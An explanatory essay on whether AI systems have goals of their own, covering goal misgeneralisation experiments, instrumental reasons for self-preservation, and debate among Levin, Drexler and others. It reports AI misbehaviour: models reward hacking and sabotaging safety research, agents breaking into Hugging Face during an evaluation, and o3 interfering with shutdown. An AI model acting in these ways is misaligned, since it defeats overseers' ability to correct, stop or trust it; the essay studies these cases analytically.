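Levin thinks it is a mistake to look for a line between organisms and machines. He counts a thermostat as a simple agent, with many degrees of agency between it and a person. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, he adds that even simple systems have goals and motivations that are not in their algorithms or engineering design. He compares AI systems to children, whose parents influence them but do not choose all their tendencies.

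A computer normally sorts a list of numbers by applying one procedure to the whole list. In a 2024 study by Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, each number instead followed its own rule for when to swap places with a neighbour, and some "damaged" numbers could not move properly. The lists still largely sorted themselves. They sometimes became less orderly for a while before becoming more orderly, as though they were getting round the damaged numbers. When the numbers in a list followed two different rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster partway through, although neither rule specified this.

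The way the numbers gather is surprising, but a surprising result is not necessarily a goal. No law about ice specifies the steady length of a particular glacier either. Someone could test whether the numbers really tend to gather by breaking up the groups halfway through and seeing whether they form again. The temporary disorder looks more like a detour, which a glacier could not make. But a fixed rule can produce a detour that nothing chose, as when a Portia spider reaches its prey by following horizontal lines.

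Levin is probably right that there is no sharp line, since a thermostat can gain abilities one at a time, but it does not follow that a thermostat and a child have goals in nearly the same sense. He also makes the useful point that a language model's words may be a poor guide to whatever mind it has. A model might write movingly about wanting to live because people write that way, while any motivation of its own was unrelated to the words. This possibility is hard to test until someone says what behaviour would reveal the hidden motivation.

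### What training selects for

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues against expecting AI systems to resemble animals. Evolution works on whole organisms, and those that die before reproducing leave no descendants, so all of an animal's abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its performance on tasks, and does not reward it for staying in existence.

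According to Drexler, AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, which means that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He notes that even training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. He also doubts that there is a single thing that could want to survive, because a company may run thousands of copies of a model, combine them with other models and discard them when the job is finished.

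The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks people confuse two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature has drives that persist in every situation and belong to a coherent self, while a digital system has narrow targets that depend on the context. If nobody asks the system anything, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

Sitting still is not good evidence that a machine lacks goals. A spider may wait in her web all day, and a program can keep a language model running by feeding its output back to it as the next prompt. A commenter in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* says that language models do not seem to have preferences that are coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding program is meant to supply them. Such preferences may belong to the whole agent, including the prompt and program, and not to the model alone.

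Drexler's argument is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent machine will have a built-in drive to survive, but the title of his essay makes a much stronger claim. Dogs, which he uses as a comparison because people bred them to be useful and pleasing, certainly want things, though they inherited many of their drives from wolves and an AI system has no such ancestors. Drexler accepts in the essay that AI systems can represent goals and act on them, and that they can learn survival-oriented behaviour from human writing or from some kinds of training. According to a note in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay on his site, the earlier essay's title "drops important qualifiers".

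### A coin at the end of the level

A machine can also learn to pursue something its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. The researchers trained an agent by rewarding it only when it reached the coin, and it became good at the game.

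The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still avoided the monsters and jumped over the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always led to the same place, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often.

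This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that jumped about at random when the coin moved would also have failed, but its behaviour would not have suggested a different goal.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it was always worth picking one up. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. It had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake, and not only to open chests.

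Wright's plankton, which respond to light, are a natural example of much the same thing. In both cases a process rewarded one thing, and the system came to track another that correlated with it. This makes it harder to see a difference in kind between evolved and trained goals, at least in how they arise.

Evidence from a similar agent suggests that a goal like "go to the end" can be more than a description of behaviour. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven groups of units inside the agent that tracked where the cheese was, and they could often make the mouse head somewhere else by changing the activity of these units. This is evidence that the agent represented reaching the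 cheese as a goal, and that a tendency to go to the corner competed with it.

Language models can pick up unintended tendencies too. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. In one test it sabotaged a piece of safety research about 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved far less elsewhere. Rewarding the same behaviour can therefore produce quite different dispositions, so developers cannot infer a system's goals from the rewards they gave it.

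In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber-security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Describing a motive in this way explains what a system does, but leaves open whether achieving the goal makes any difference to the system itself.

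### Unintended, intrinsic and important to its holder

An unintended goal is one that no designer or user meant a system to have. The CoinRun agent's goal of reaching the end of the level is unintended, but that depends on what the researchers wanted as much as on the agent. If they had wanted it to run to the end, the same network would have had an intended goal.

Whether the agent's goal is also intrinsic depends on the definition. If a goal is intrinsic whenever the system's own organisation keeps the pursuit going, the agent's goal may qualify, but so may a thermostat's, even though somebody intended it. If the system must also have a stake in the outcome, the agent's goal does not qualify, even though it arose by accident in training, because nothing happens to the network when it fails to reach the end.

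A goal matters to its holder if success or failure makes a difference from the holder's own point of view. This usually involves feeling something, such as disappointment. A goal can be intrinsic without mattering to whatever has it. A bacterium, for example, might have an intrinsic goal of finding food and feel nothing about it. A goal can also matter a great deal to someone who got it from another person, as when a nurse takes on a patient's goal of walking again and is heartbroken when he cannot.

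Botelho and colleagues make a similar distinction within machines. They call a concern "cold" if a system has the information that something helps or hinders its goals, and "phenomenal" if it also feels that this matters. They claim only cold concerns for their program. A language model's statement that it is afraid of being switched off is little evidence of phenomenal concern, because its training text contains many such statements by real and fictional people.

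### Danger without desire

A chess program can beat a person without caring whether it wins. Much of the worry about AI depends on this kind of effectiveness, not on whether a machine has feelings about its goals. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes them as accepting that AI has no desires of its own but arguing that people can still reason about it as though it did. The post is sceptical that we should reason this way, but if doing so predicts what a machine will do, the machine's lack of desires does little to reduce the worry.

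Fourie explains how a goal that people impose on a machine can lead to other goals that they did not impose. Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary if a certain end requires it. For instance, a saw has to be hard to cut wood. Similarly, a machine usually has to keep running to complete a long task, and may need more computing power or money. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The robot may therefore act to stay switched on, even though its survival means nothing to it and the coffee is for someone else.

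Drexler points out that this reasoning applies only to systems that pursue final goals, not to those that only reason about them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that a limited task, such as finishing a report on time and within a budget, gives a system little reason to seize resources. This is a good argument for giving AI systems limited tasks, but it is less reassuring about systems that have learned a goal other than the one in their instructions.

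A limited task can also cause trouble. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for another one. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind looked into similar behaviour in one of the company's own models and found that it stopped when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. This suggests that the model was trying to finish its work and not to save itself. (Palisade later reported that several models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to.)

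Whether a model resists shutdown to finish its work or to save itself matters a great deal to someone asking if these models fear death. For someone who has to be able to turn the computer off, it matters mainly because it affects what will fix the problem. Clearer instructions may be enough for a system that resists because it is trying to do what it was asked. They would probably do less for a system that had learned in training to keep going whatever anyone told it, and such a system could be just as hard to stop even if it felt nothing.
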